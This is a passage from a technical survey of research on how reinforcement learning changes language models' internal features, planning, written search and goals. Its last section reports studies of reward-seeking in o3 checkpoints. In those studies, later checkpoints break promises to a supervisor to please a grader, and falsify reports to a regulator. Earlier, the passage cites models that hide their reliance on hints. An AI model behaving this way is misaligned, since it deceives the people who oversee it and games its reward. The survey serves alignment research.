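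Like the smaller tuned models, the base models could do the arithmetic but did not use the result early enough to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training data explains the difference, because sentences with "a" and "an" are closer to pretraining text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of maths. If tuning had strengthened planning in general, it should have helped with both tasks. These tests measured only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether the tuned models used different features to plan.

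### Separating RL from the rest of post-training

All these comparisons are between a base model and a version that had been through instruction tuning, often followed by other training stages. Some newer studies compare checkpoints from immediately before and after RL, or from different points during it, but they measure things other than planning.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) shows that RL can itself make a model's output more predictable. The study applied supervised fine-tuning for instruction following to Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and then trained it with RL. During RL, the model's probabilities for the first token of its response became more concentrated. A probe at the end of the prompt might therefore do better after RL even if the model had not learned to plan. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after RL still requires the controls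 above.

The separate stages can also have very different effects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested four checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each prompt assigned tasks to several items, added distracting text and then asked for one item's task.

| Checkpoint | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|
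| Base model | 194 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 |
| After preference training | 49 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 48 |

A probe's accuracy at identifying the right task rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Almost none of the improvement came from RL, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown. The test measures whether a model can retrieve something stated in the prompt, so planning might develop differently.

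Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed a version of Olmo 3 as RL on programming problems was applied directly to the base model. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% during RL. When they trained a new probe for each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so just over half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. Researchers who reused a base model's probe to study planning could wrongly conclude that RL had weakened a plan when it had only changed how the model represented it.

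*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed to study planning, because it intervenes on matched checkpoints from before and after RL. It examined a direction in the model's activations that is related to whether outcomes are good or bad. In one setting, a measure of how well this direction predicted value rose from 0.033 before RL to 0.376 after. Removing the direction eliminated 19% of a cue's effect on the model's behaviour after RL, compared with 2% before.

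This is evidence that RL can give an existing representation more control over a model, but not that RL improves foresight. When the researchers fitted the direction to activations from after an outcome and used it to detect anticipation of that outcome, its score fell from 0.769 before RL to 0.656 after RL, where 0.5 is chance.

Researchers could test planning the same way by repeating the couplet experiments on the separate Olmo 3 checkpoints. They would compute new steering directions for each checkpoint and adjust for how often it rhymes. If RL strengthened planning, steering toward a new rhyme should do more to make the earlier words fit that rhyme after RL than just before RL.

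## How far does RL move a model from its base?

Researchers have measured how much RL changes a model's outputs and internal features. In small models, RL alters the features only slightly, and much of the change is in the format of answers. But RL can also add abilities that the starting model lacked for practical purposes. Neither finding shows whether RL turns a predictor into an optimizer, because a small change could let search machinery already in the model control its output.

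### The best response to a penalty

Given the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, we can calculate what RL would ideally produce. Let p(x) be the base model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) the tuned model's probability and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(x)·r(x) − b·Σ q(x)·ln[q(x)/p(x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the base model, and b sets how heavily it counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible q is

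q*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)·exp(r(x)/b) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange this formula into r(x) = b·ln[q*(x)/p(x)] + b·ln Z and substitute it into J. The p(x) terms cancel, which leaves

J(q) = b·ln Z − b·Σ q(x)·ln[q(x)/q*(x)].

Training cannot change the first term. The remaining sum is the divergence of q from q*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so J is highest at q = q*.

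Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a puzzle 5% of the time. The right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and b is 0.2. The right answer's weight becomes 0.05 × e⁵, or about 7.42, while the other answers keep their combined weight of 0.95. The probability of the right answer rises to 7.42/8.37, or about 89%, at a divergence of about 2.3 nats. Raising it to 100% would increase the penalty by more than the reward, so J would fall from 0.425 to 0.401.

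As b approaches zero, the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. With the penalty, answers that earn equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

### Similar outputs, different mechanisms

The formula specifies how often a model should give each answer, but not how to arrive at it. Korbak and colleagues note that filtering a base model's samples can imitate such an update without any training. In the puzzle example, a program could keep all of the base model's right answers and 0.7% of its wrong ones. It would need about 18 samples on average to get an answer it kept, and that answer would be right 89% of the time. This program generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one, so it performs a search. A network that had memorised the solution could give the same answers with the same probabilities, so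 both would be 2.3 nats from the base model.

The formula also closely resembles the noisy maximiser behind the MEG score, with 1/b in place of β and the base model in place of uniform guessing. The same outputs therefore fit the descriptions of a predictor and a maximiser equally well.

A large divergence is not a reliable sign of search either. If RL trained a model to open every answer with a phrase that the base model used once in a million answers, the divergence would be at least 13.8 nats, six times as large as in the puzzle example.

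Some current recipes omit the penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained without it, following two earlier recipes. When they added a small penalty back, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt but solved far fewer problems in 128 attempts. We would expect a penalty to preserve variety, so this result suggests that real training can end up far from the theoretical optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that removing the penalty may matter little in practice if developers stop training at a chosen divergence from the base model, although the mathematical result does not cover that case.

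### Tracking features across checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured change inside the network. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would produce different lists of features, so they trained a single autoencoder for each layer they studied, on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of one RL run. The run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 600 steps. This model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study measures what RL adds to a chat model rather than what it does to a model trained only to predict text.

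Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest change in average activation was more than four times as big in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. RL mostly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step. It weakened features for the things and units mentioned in a problem.

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so better formatting alone could raise the score. To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the starting model's layer 27 activations.

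| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues conclude that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, though in this test the steered model slightly outscored the RL model. RL's gain was mostly in formatting. The share of answers that were correct regardless of format rose by only 3.3 points after RL, well within the margin of error.

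They also tested whether RL made new problems solvable, using a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When it always chose its most likely token, this model got 29 school maths problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the model before RL, it solved all 29 at least once, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time.

Longer training had a larger effect on reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, the share of answers correct in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. The RL model also relied on a small set of features for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by only 0.8 points. But artificially activating the arithmetic features in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from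 RL. The arithmetic features stayed active as the RL model wrote but faded in the starting model. RL therefore seems to have helped the model sustain a computation, which a fixed push toward better formatting can't reproduce.

The method could miss a new search process because the autoencoder left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained and the researchers measured drift only at the last token of the prompt. Drift also depends on the prompts. In one heavily trained run, the model's average response to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a bare answer, but it still wrote solutions of normal length to new problems.

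*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic mistakes, that RL with verifiable rewards improves performance by changing the model's final output probabilities rather than how it represents reasoning errors.

### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one copy each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, both base models, with RL and another with supervised fine-tuning, using the same 47,000 maths problems. The supervised copies learned from a stronger model's written solutions, while the RL copies were rewarded only for correct final answers, with no divergence penalty.

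The comparison used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several models' activations with one shared set of features but learns a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vectors are equally large in the base and tuned models, both models use it, but if the vector is large only in the tuned model, training probably added the feature. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features of this second kind, and RL produced few. The supervised model's most distinctive features also appeared early and lasted, while the RL model's kept changing until late in training.

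The researchers then looked for features that explain the RL models' better results on non-maths questions. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were consistently more active in the RL model across five sets of questions. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14 to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them made the base models solve 13 to 56%.

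These results suggest that RL can work by strengthening a few features that the base model already has. But the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. The base model had answered all of them wrongly, so changing its answers could not lower its score. Random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features the researchers found.

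Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to answer. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on a five-option test of common sense, about the same as guessing, and its RL version scored 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 77.6% on that test, and RL did not improve its score.

Du and colleagues found that the largest changes came near the output. Shi and colleagues could not check this because they examined only the middle layer of each model. Both groups concluded that RL mostly reuses existing features.

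### A game that researchers can solve completely

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can calculate the best moves in all of them. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used RL to train three small instruction-tuned models to play it. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the most, choosing a best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% after.

The model did about as well on positions it had not trained on as on those it had, so its improvement was not just memorisation. It also learned more than how to avoid illegal moves, because in positions with at least five legal moves it chose a best one 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal play.

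Nevertheless, probes found no new strategic information in the model's activations after RL. Probes at the end of the prompt identified whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly, both before and after RL. They were much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether the player could force a win or had to block, scoring 0.686 before RL and 0.684 after, where 0.5 is chance.

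RL did change how the model arranged the information. In the middle layers, the share of variation along the activations' main direction explained by whose turn it was fell from 15% before RL to 6% after, while the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 20%. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model had learned to make better use of facts stated in the prompt and had not developed strategic concepts.

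Another test compares the model's moves on rotated or reflected versions of the same board. If each version has a single best move, a complete search would always choose corresponding moves. The trained model did so about 60% of the time, which is good evidence that it did not run a complete search reliably. But this figure does not show that the model ignored symmetry. The model found the best move in only 62% of positions with a single best move, so it would get both versions right only about 39% of the time if its successes on them were independent.

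The researchers also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards that differed in the location of one piece and in their best move. Patching layer 25 of 28 at the answer made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. This shows where the chosen move becomes fixed, but not how the model chose it. Activations so close to the output may carry the choice itself, as in the grid study.

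The probes read activations before the model began its written reasoning, so they would miss a search carried out in the text. In one response, the model wrote that its move would force its opponent to block a particular square. The move was optimal, but the model misdescribed the board. Nagar and Tan consider this more consistent with using cues from the prompt than with searching from the actual position.

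### Does RL add abilities?

The feature studies bear on a dispute over whether RL teaches models to solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more likely. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a base model does as well as its RL version when both get many attempts, RL may only have made the base model's rare successes more frequent.

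Yue and colleagues found that RL models did better when given one attempt, but that base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

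The base model also gave the RL model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions. That test used only two problems, so it only weakly supports the researchers' broader claim that the base model already contains all the RL model's reasoning paths.

The way common RL algorithms learn partly explains this. For each problem, they sample a group of answers and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that if every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. They gave models a few solutions from a stronger teacher for problems near or beyond the limit of the models' ability, then continued with RL. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the starting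 models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher supplied the new solutions, so this does not show that RL would have found them by itself.

Experiments on artificial tasks give stronger evidence that RL can add abilities:

- In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model failed all the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, by combining short steps it had learned in pretraining into complete procedures.
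- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts solved all of them after RL in several stages.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain such abilities just by becoming more reliable at each step. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time.

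Combining skills may require its own training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on separate skills brought little or no gain on tasks that combined them, while RL on the combined tasks clearly helped. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve longer chains of problems only if supervised training had already included two-part chains. Without them, RL on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model had each skill separately.

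The two sides disagree less than it seems. A base model gives almost any answer a tiny probability, so whether it can already solve a problem depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. RL can therefore make a solution practically available for the first time just by raising its probability.

The dispute also leaves open whether RL produces optimizers. A model that learns to carry out ten steps reliably has gained an ability, but it need not compare alternatives. Conversely, a base model might solve a problem once in a hundred attempts because it occasionally runs a search, and RL could make that search routine. The experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) are more relevant. RL mainly helped models carry out solutions they already knew how to find, and weak planning still limited them on unfamiliar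 problems.

### What small drift rules out

Small drift is some evidence that RL did not turn these models into optimizers by building a large search mechanism from scratch. We might expect such a mechanism to add many new features, especially in the middle layers, but neither feature study found them. The evidence covers only small models and fairly short training, and both methods could miss a mechanism that their features captured poorly.

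*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights change almost linearly during RL, and takes this as evidence that RL amplifies existing reasoning. The near-linear change also makes an elaborate new mechanism less likely, but a steady change in weights can still cause an abrupt change in behaviour when one computation becomes stronger than another.

Small drift is much weaker evidence against RL redirecting an existing search. If a chess engine scores every line of play and chooses the move with the highest score, changing one sign would make it choose the lowest and try to lose. It would still examine much the same positions with the same evaluation function, so comparing its internal features before and after the change might show almost no drift, even though its objective had reversed.

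In a language model, RL could weaken an override in the last layers, like the one in Leela's network. The late changes that Du and colleagues found could in principle do this, although the features they identified mostly concern formatting. RL could also make a model reward-seeking by connecting what it already knows about graders to its choice of answer. We would expect small drift in either case, but we would also expect it if RL had produced no optimizer.

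## Does RL teach a model to search in its written reasoning?

A model whose internal features barely change during RL can still learn to search by writing. On the number puzzle from the first section, it might write that 8 × 4 − 8 makes 24, then write that this leaves out the 7 and try something else. RL makes models better at proposing options in text and choosing among them. But in the experiments that trace this ability's origins, the models had already learned its parts by predicting text. The search a model writes also does not always determine its answer.

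### How text extends a search

A model's fixed number of layers limits how much it can search in a single forward pass. Written reasoning lets the search continue over thousands of passes, with the text serving as memory. The model writes a candidate, evaluates it in later passes, and writes what to try next. Hu and colleagues cite research that attributes reasoning models' gains to longer reasoning text rather than more computation per token.

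Search in a model's written reasoning does not show whether the model is an optimizer or a predictor. Suppose a base model continues the notes of someone who solves puzzles by trial and error. To predict those notes well, it has to write plausible attempts, detect when they fail and stop when one works. If each attempt depends on earlier failures, the model is searching, even though it is only predicting what the puzzle-solver would write.

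### Backtracking in base models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a number puzzle in which the target varies. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama did.

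To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained them, then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits, while meaningless filler of the same length did not help. This is good evidence that RL needs some backtracking to build on, since it can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts. When the examples showed all four habits the researchers studied, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

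Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model could reason well if something else selected the kind of step to take. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and trained a steering direction for each kind. The base model then generated answers while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

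Steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on maths problems for four models trained with RL directly from a base model, though it was applied to only 5 to 12% of tokens. It closed 11% of the gap for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In the two RL pairs used for controls, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows.

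RL still plays an important role, because a search needs a rule for when to drop one option and try another, and here that rule came from the RL model. The steering directions may also carry some of what RL taught, because the researchers trained them to reproduce the RL model's next tokens. On competition maths, the two larger models closed only 49 to 60% of the gap. QwQ-32B, which had supervised training on reasoning before RL, closed about 20%, so the result may not extend to the more common recipe of supervised training followed by RL.

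### Chess models that write out lines of play

It is hard to know how much backtracking these base models saw in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training chess models from scratch. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, read and wrote only chess moves, and first learned to predict moves in human games.

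Supervised fine-tuning then taught the chess models to write out a search as a tree of moves, followed by the winning line. To build the tree for each puzzle, the researchers sampled several continuations from a pretrained model, merged those that began the same way, and wrote out the result branch by branch. The tree format therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, not from RL. The trees list moves but no evaluations, so any evaluation has to happen inside the network.

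In the RL stage, a model earned a reward only if every move it played matched the puzzle's solution. The main RL experiments used four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. To see how RL changed the choice of moves, the researchers sampled 128 trees per puzzle and calculated

p(a | s) = average over trees r of p(a | s, r),

where s is the position, a is a legal move and r is a tree the model wrote.

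On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the correct move more likely when it was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move. RL eventually made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

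RL did more than make the models more decisive. If that had been its only effect, the new probabilities would be proportional to the old ones raised to some power α above 1. In the 50-million-parameter model, the best fit after 750 steps was α = 1.35, which accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. This does not show that the model searched better, because a model that had only learned to recognise more patterns on the board would also change its preferences differently in each position.

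The trees themselves provide more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues followed them through RL in the models with 20 million and 50 million parameters.

| Property of the written search | Change during RL |
|---|---|
| Branching | Increased modestly |
| Maximum depth | Stayed flat or fell slightly |
| Quality of the moves considered | Improved, more for the model's own moves than for the opponent's replies |
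| Correct move appears in the tree | More often |
| Model plays the best move it considered | More often |

The models also returned more often to lines they had already considered, departing from the orderly traversal in their training examples. Long lines remained difficult, and after 1,000 steps few of the larger model's trees contained a correct line four moves long, counting both sides' moves.

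RL therefore improved the candidates and the choice among them but did not deepen the search. The better choices are the change most relevant to whether the model is an optimizer. The trees contain no evaluations of the lines, so the network either evaluates them itself or recognises the right move from the board and would play it anyway. Researchers could test this by giving the models from before and after RL the same trees, with the winning line removed from some. A model that still played the winning move would not be relying on the written search.

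### Choosing a method without comparing methods

*Select and Improve* describes a gain that can look like search but may not involve any. A small Qwen model did arithmetic with 11 numbers that had been given made-up names. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The supervised training examples used two methods, working forward through the operations and undoing them from the end, with the method chosen at random for each problem.

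*Select and Improve* reports that accuracy on problems with six to nine operations rose from 47.0% before RL to 95.7% after. Within about 40 training steps, the model learned to work forward when the problem gave the start and backward when it gave the result. Models taught only one method stayed at about 11 to 12% accuracy on problems that method did not suit, and no new method appeared during RL.

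The trained model doesn't need to compare the two methods, because the wording of the problem shows which one to use. The comparison happened during training, when RL reinforced whichever method succeeded. A better test for search would use problems where the model can't tell which method is best until it has tried both.

### Predicting an outcome before acting

A model can also search by working out what an action would do before taking it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. It then tested the model as an agent without further training. The model's success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from about 33% to 40%. When the model explicitly predicted the environment's response in its written reasoning,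 it was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% before this RL.

In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before RL, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, tried several variants and ran out of time. After RL, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up the route. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and completed the task.

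This resembles the evaluation step of a search, because the model rejects an action after predicting that it would fail. But this RL rewarded accurate predictions directly, so the result does not show that rewarding completed tasks would teach a model to simulate outcomes. The accuracy figures cover only turns with an explicit prediction, and the two versions of the model may have made predictions about different situations. The predictions also may not have determined the model's actions. Researchers could test this by replacing a prediction in the text with its opposite and checking whether the model acts differently.

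### Does the written search determine the answer?

A model can earn a reward for its final answer without relying on what it writes first. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this reliance by cutting the reasoning short. If the reasoning has T tokens, and pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after reading only the first k, the score is

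CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning and the sum runs from k = 1 to T. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the truncated reasoning changes the probability of the answer. A score near zero means that the model was about as likely to give the answer without most of its reasoning.

The researchers trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. RL lowered the score on 19 of them, and 18 ended below 0.1. The score rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. Countdown was one of the puzzles where reasoning became more important, perhaps because its solutions are hard to find without trying several options.

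A model can score low even when its written reasoning was useful. For example, a model that finds the answer in its first few lines and uses the rest to check it would score low, because the score averages over all the tokens. The training recipe also matters. Yu and colleagues found that a little supervised training on good worked solutions before RL and an extra reward for relying on the reasoning each made the reasoning more important.

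Difficulty also mattered in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict each model's final answer from activations partway through its reasoning. They also had another model judge, from the text alone, whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, this gap was much smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

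Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, which suggests that they often accompany a real change in the answer the model favours. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as the shift, and a hard question could cause both. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found written reflection mostly confirms an answer the model already has.

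Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning models trained with RL acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it reasoned in writing. The features active in both cases accounted for nearly all the measured effect on the answer, and those active only during written reasoning added almost nothing. The model may therefore use much the same computation either way, although the text could still supply intermediate results which that computation uses.

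### What tests of the network or the text can miss

A test of one forward pass may find no search in a model that searches well in text, because each pass might only propose an option or judge the previous one. The tic-tac-toe probes in the previous section had this limitation. Reading activations after the written reasoning does not solve the problem, because they may contain only the result. In the grid study by Arghal and colleagues, for example, the next move was easier to decode after the reasoning than before it. Researchers need to follow the process across many passes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly finds that signs of faithful reasoning lie in how content develops across layers and steps, not at any single layer.

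A test based only on the text may count backtracking as search when the model has already settled on its answer, and it may miss evaluation that the model does not write down. Early in RL, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown commented on its attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later, it just listed attempts until one worked. It still had to recognise the right one, but a count of written checks would have fallen while the model was getting better at the puzzle.

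Researchers could combine the two approaches by editing the text and observing the network. In the number puzzle, they could change the written result of a failed attempt to 24 and see whether the model stops there, recalculates or carries on as before. They could also look for activations at the end of each attempt that represent how far the result is from the target, then alter them to see whether the model accepts a wrong attempt or rejects a right one. Running these tests on the same text with checkpoints from before and after RL would show whether RL had given the model's evaluation of an attempt more control over what it writes next.

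## Does RL change what a model pursues?

A model that searches, whether in its layers or in its written reasoning, needs a standard for judging its options. RL could change that standard without changing how the model searches. During one RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it believed that users or its developers wanted the opposite. This is the most direct evidence that RL can change what a language model pursues, but it does not show that the model searches for actions its grader will reward. A smaller study of another model found fewer signs of power-seeking after RL than before.

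### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

When a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believes about its grader to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal concept of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks that grader will reward.

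The simplest approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which is sometimes enough. When a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. However, a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one case, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

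The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, style guides and news articles, written as though a made-up fact were true. These documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

Suppose f is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in one line of code. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then write programs for the same tasks, and

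grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users do not) − R(users prefer f, grader does not),

where R is the share of programs that contain f. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 40 points. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with users.

The method needs a party that disagrees with the grader because a model may assume that different parties want the same thing. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using list comprehensions. A model that only wanted to serve users could similarly assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

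Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the researchers usually compare log odds. A rise from 30% to 70% is 1.69 in log odds. A rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 points but almost as large in log odds, at 1.65.

Unlike the behavioural scores described earlier, this method can distinguish between two goals that predict the same behaviour during training, because it changes a belief that is relevant to only one of them.

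### Four checkpoints from one RL run

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from an o3 run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The three coding style choices were list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each combination of style choice, pair of parties and direction required its own fine-tuned copy, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint.

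The researchers averaged the gaps over 14 sets of coding tasks and estimated the probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Pair of parties | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

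The gaps that involved the grader clearly grew. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too, but by much less, and the others stayed flat or changed comparatively little. RL therefore did not simply make the model more responsive to preferences in general.

The rise varied by task. It was clear for every grader pair on short Python problems, but on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, the probability of a rise was only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably fell.

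These probabilities account for the limited number of programs, but not for how much the results might differ with another RL run or another round of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of one another. However, any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

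A serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, among the 20% of responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the invented preferences rose from about 1% to 11% during RL. The researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader gaps still rose, with probabilities of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's responses on any of those ten sets, so the comparison uses little data. The small changes in the other pairs are better evidence against this explanation, because a general improvement in recall should have widened those gaps too.

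It would be harder to rule out that the model became better at remembering only the grader's preferences. In one response that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a late checkpoint remembered that the grader wanted single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. If RL makes a model think of graders whenever it writes code, the gap could grow without the model comparing what the two parties want. That would still count as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, but it would not show that the model knowingly sided with the grader.

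### Breaking a promise to please the grader

The honesty tests involve a more serious conflict. In one, a model needs a tool to finish a coding task, but its supervisor makes it promise never to use that tool. Before the test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

At the first checkpoint, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap also grew from small to large in a second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

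The last checkpoint broke promises about as often before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to do so. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

At the first checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break promises less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the large number of documents about honesty made it more honest in general. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, so the result does not show how far the effect would extend to unfamiliar situations.

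### Checking the method on models with known aims

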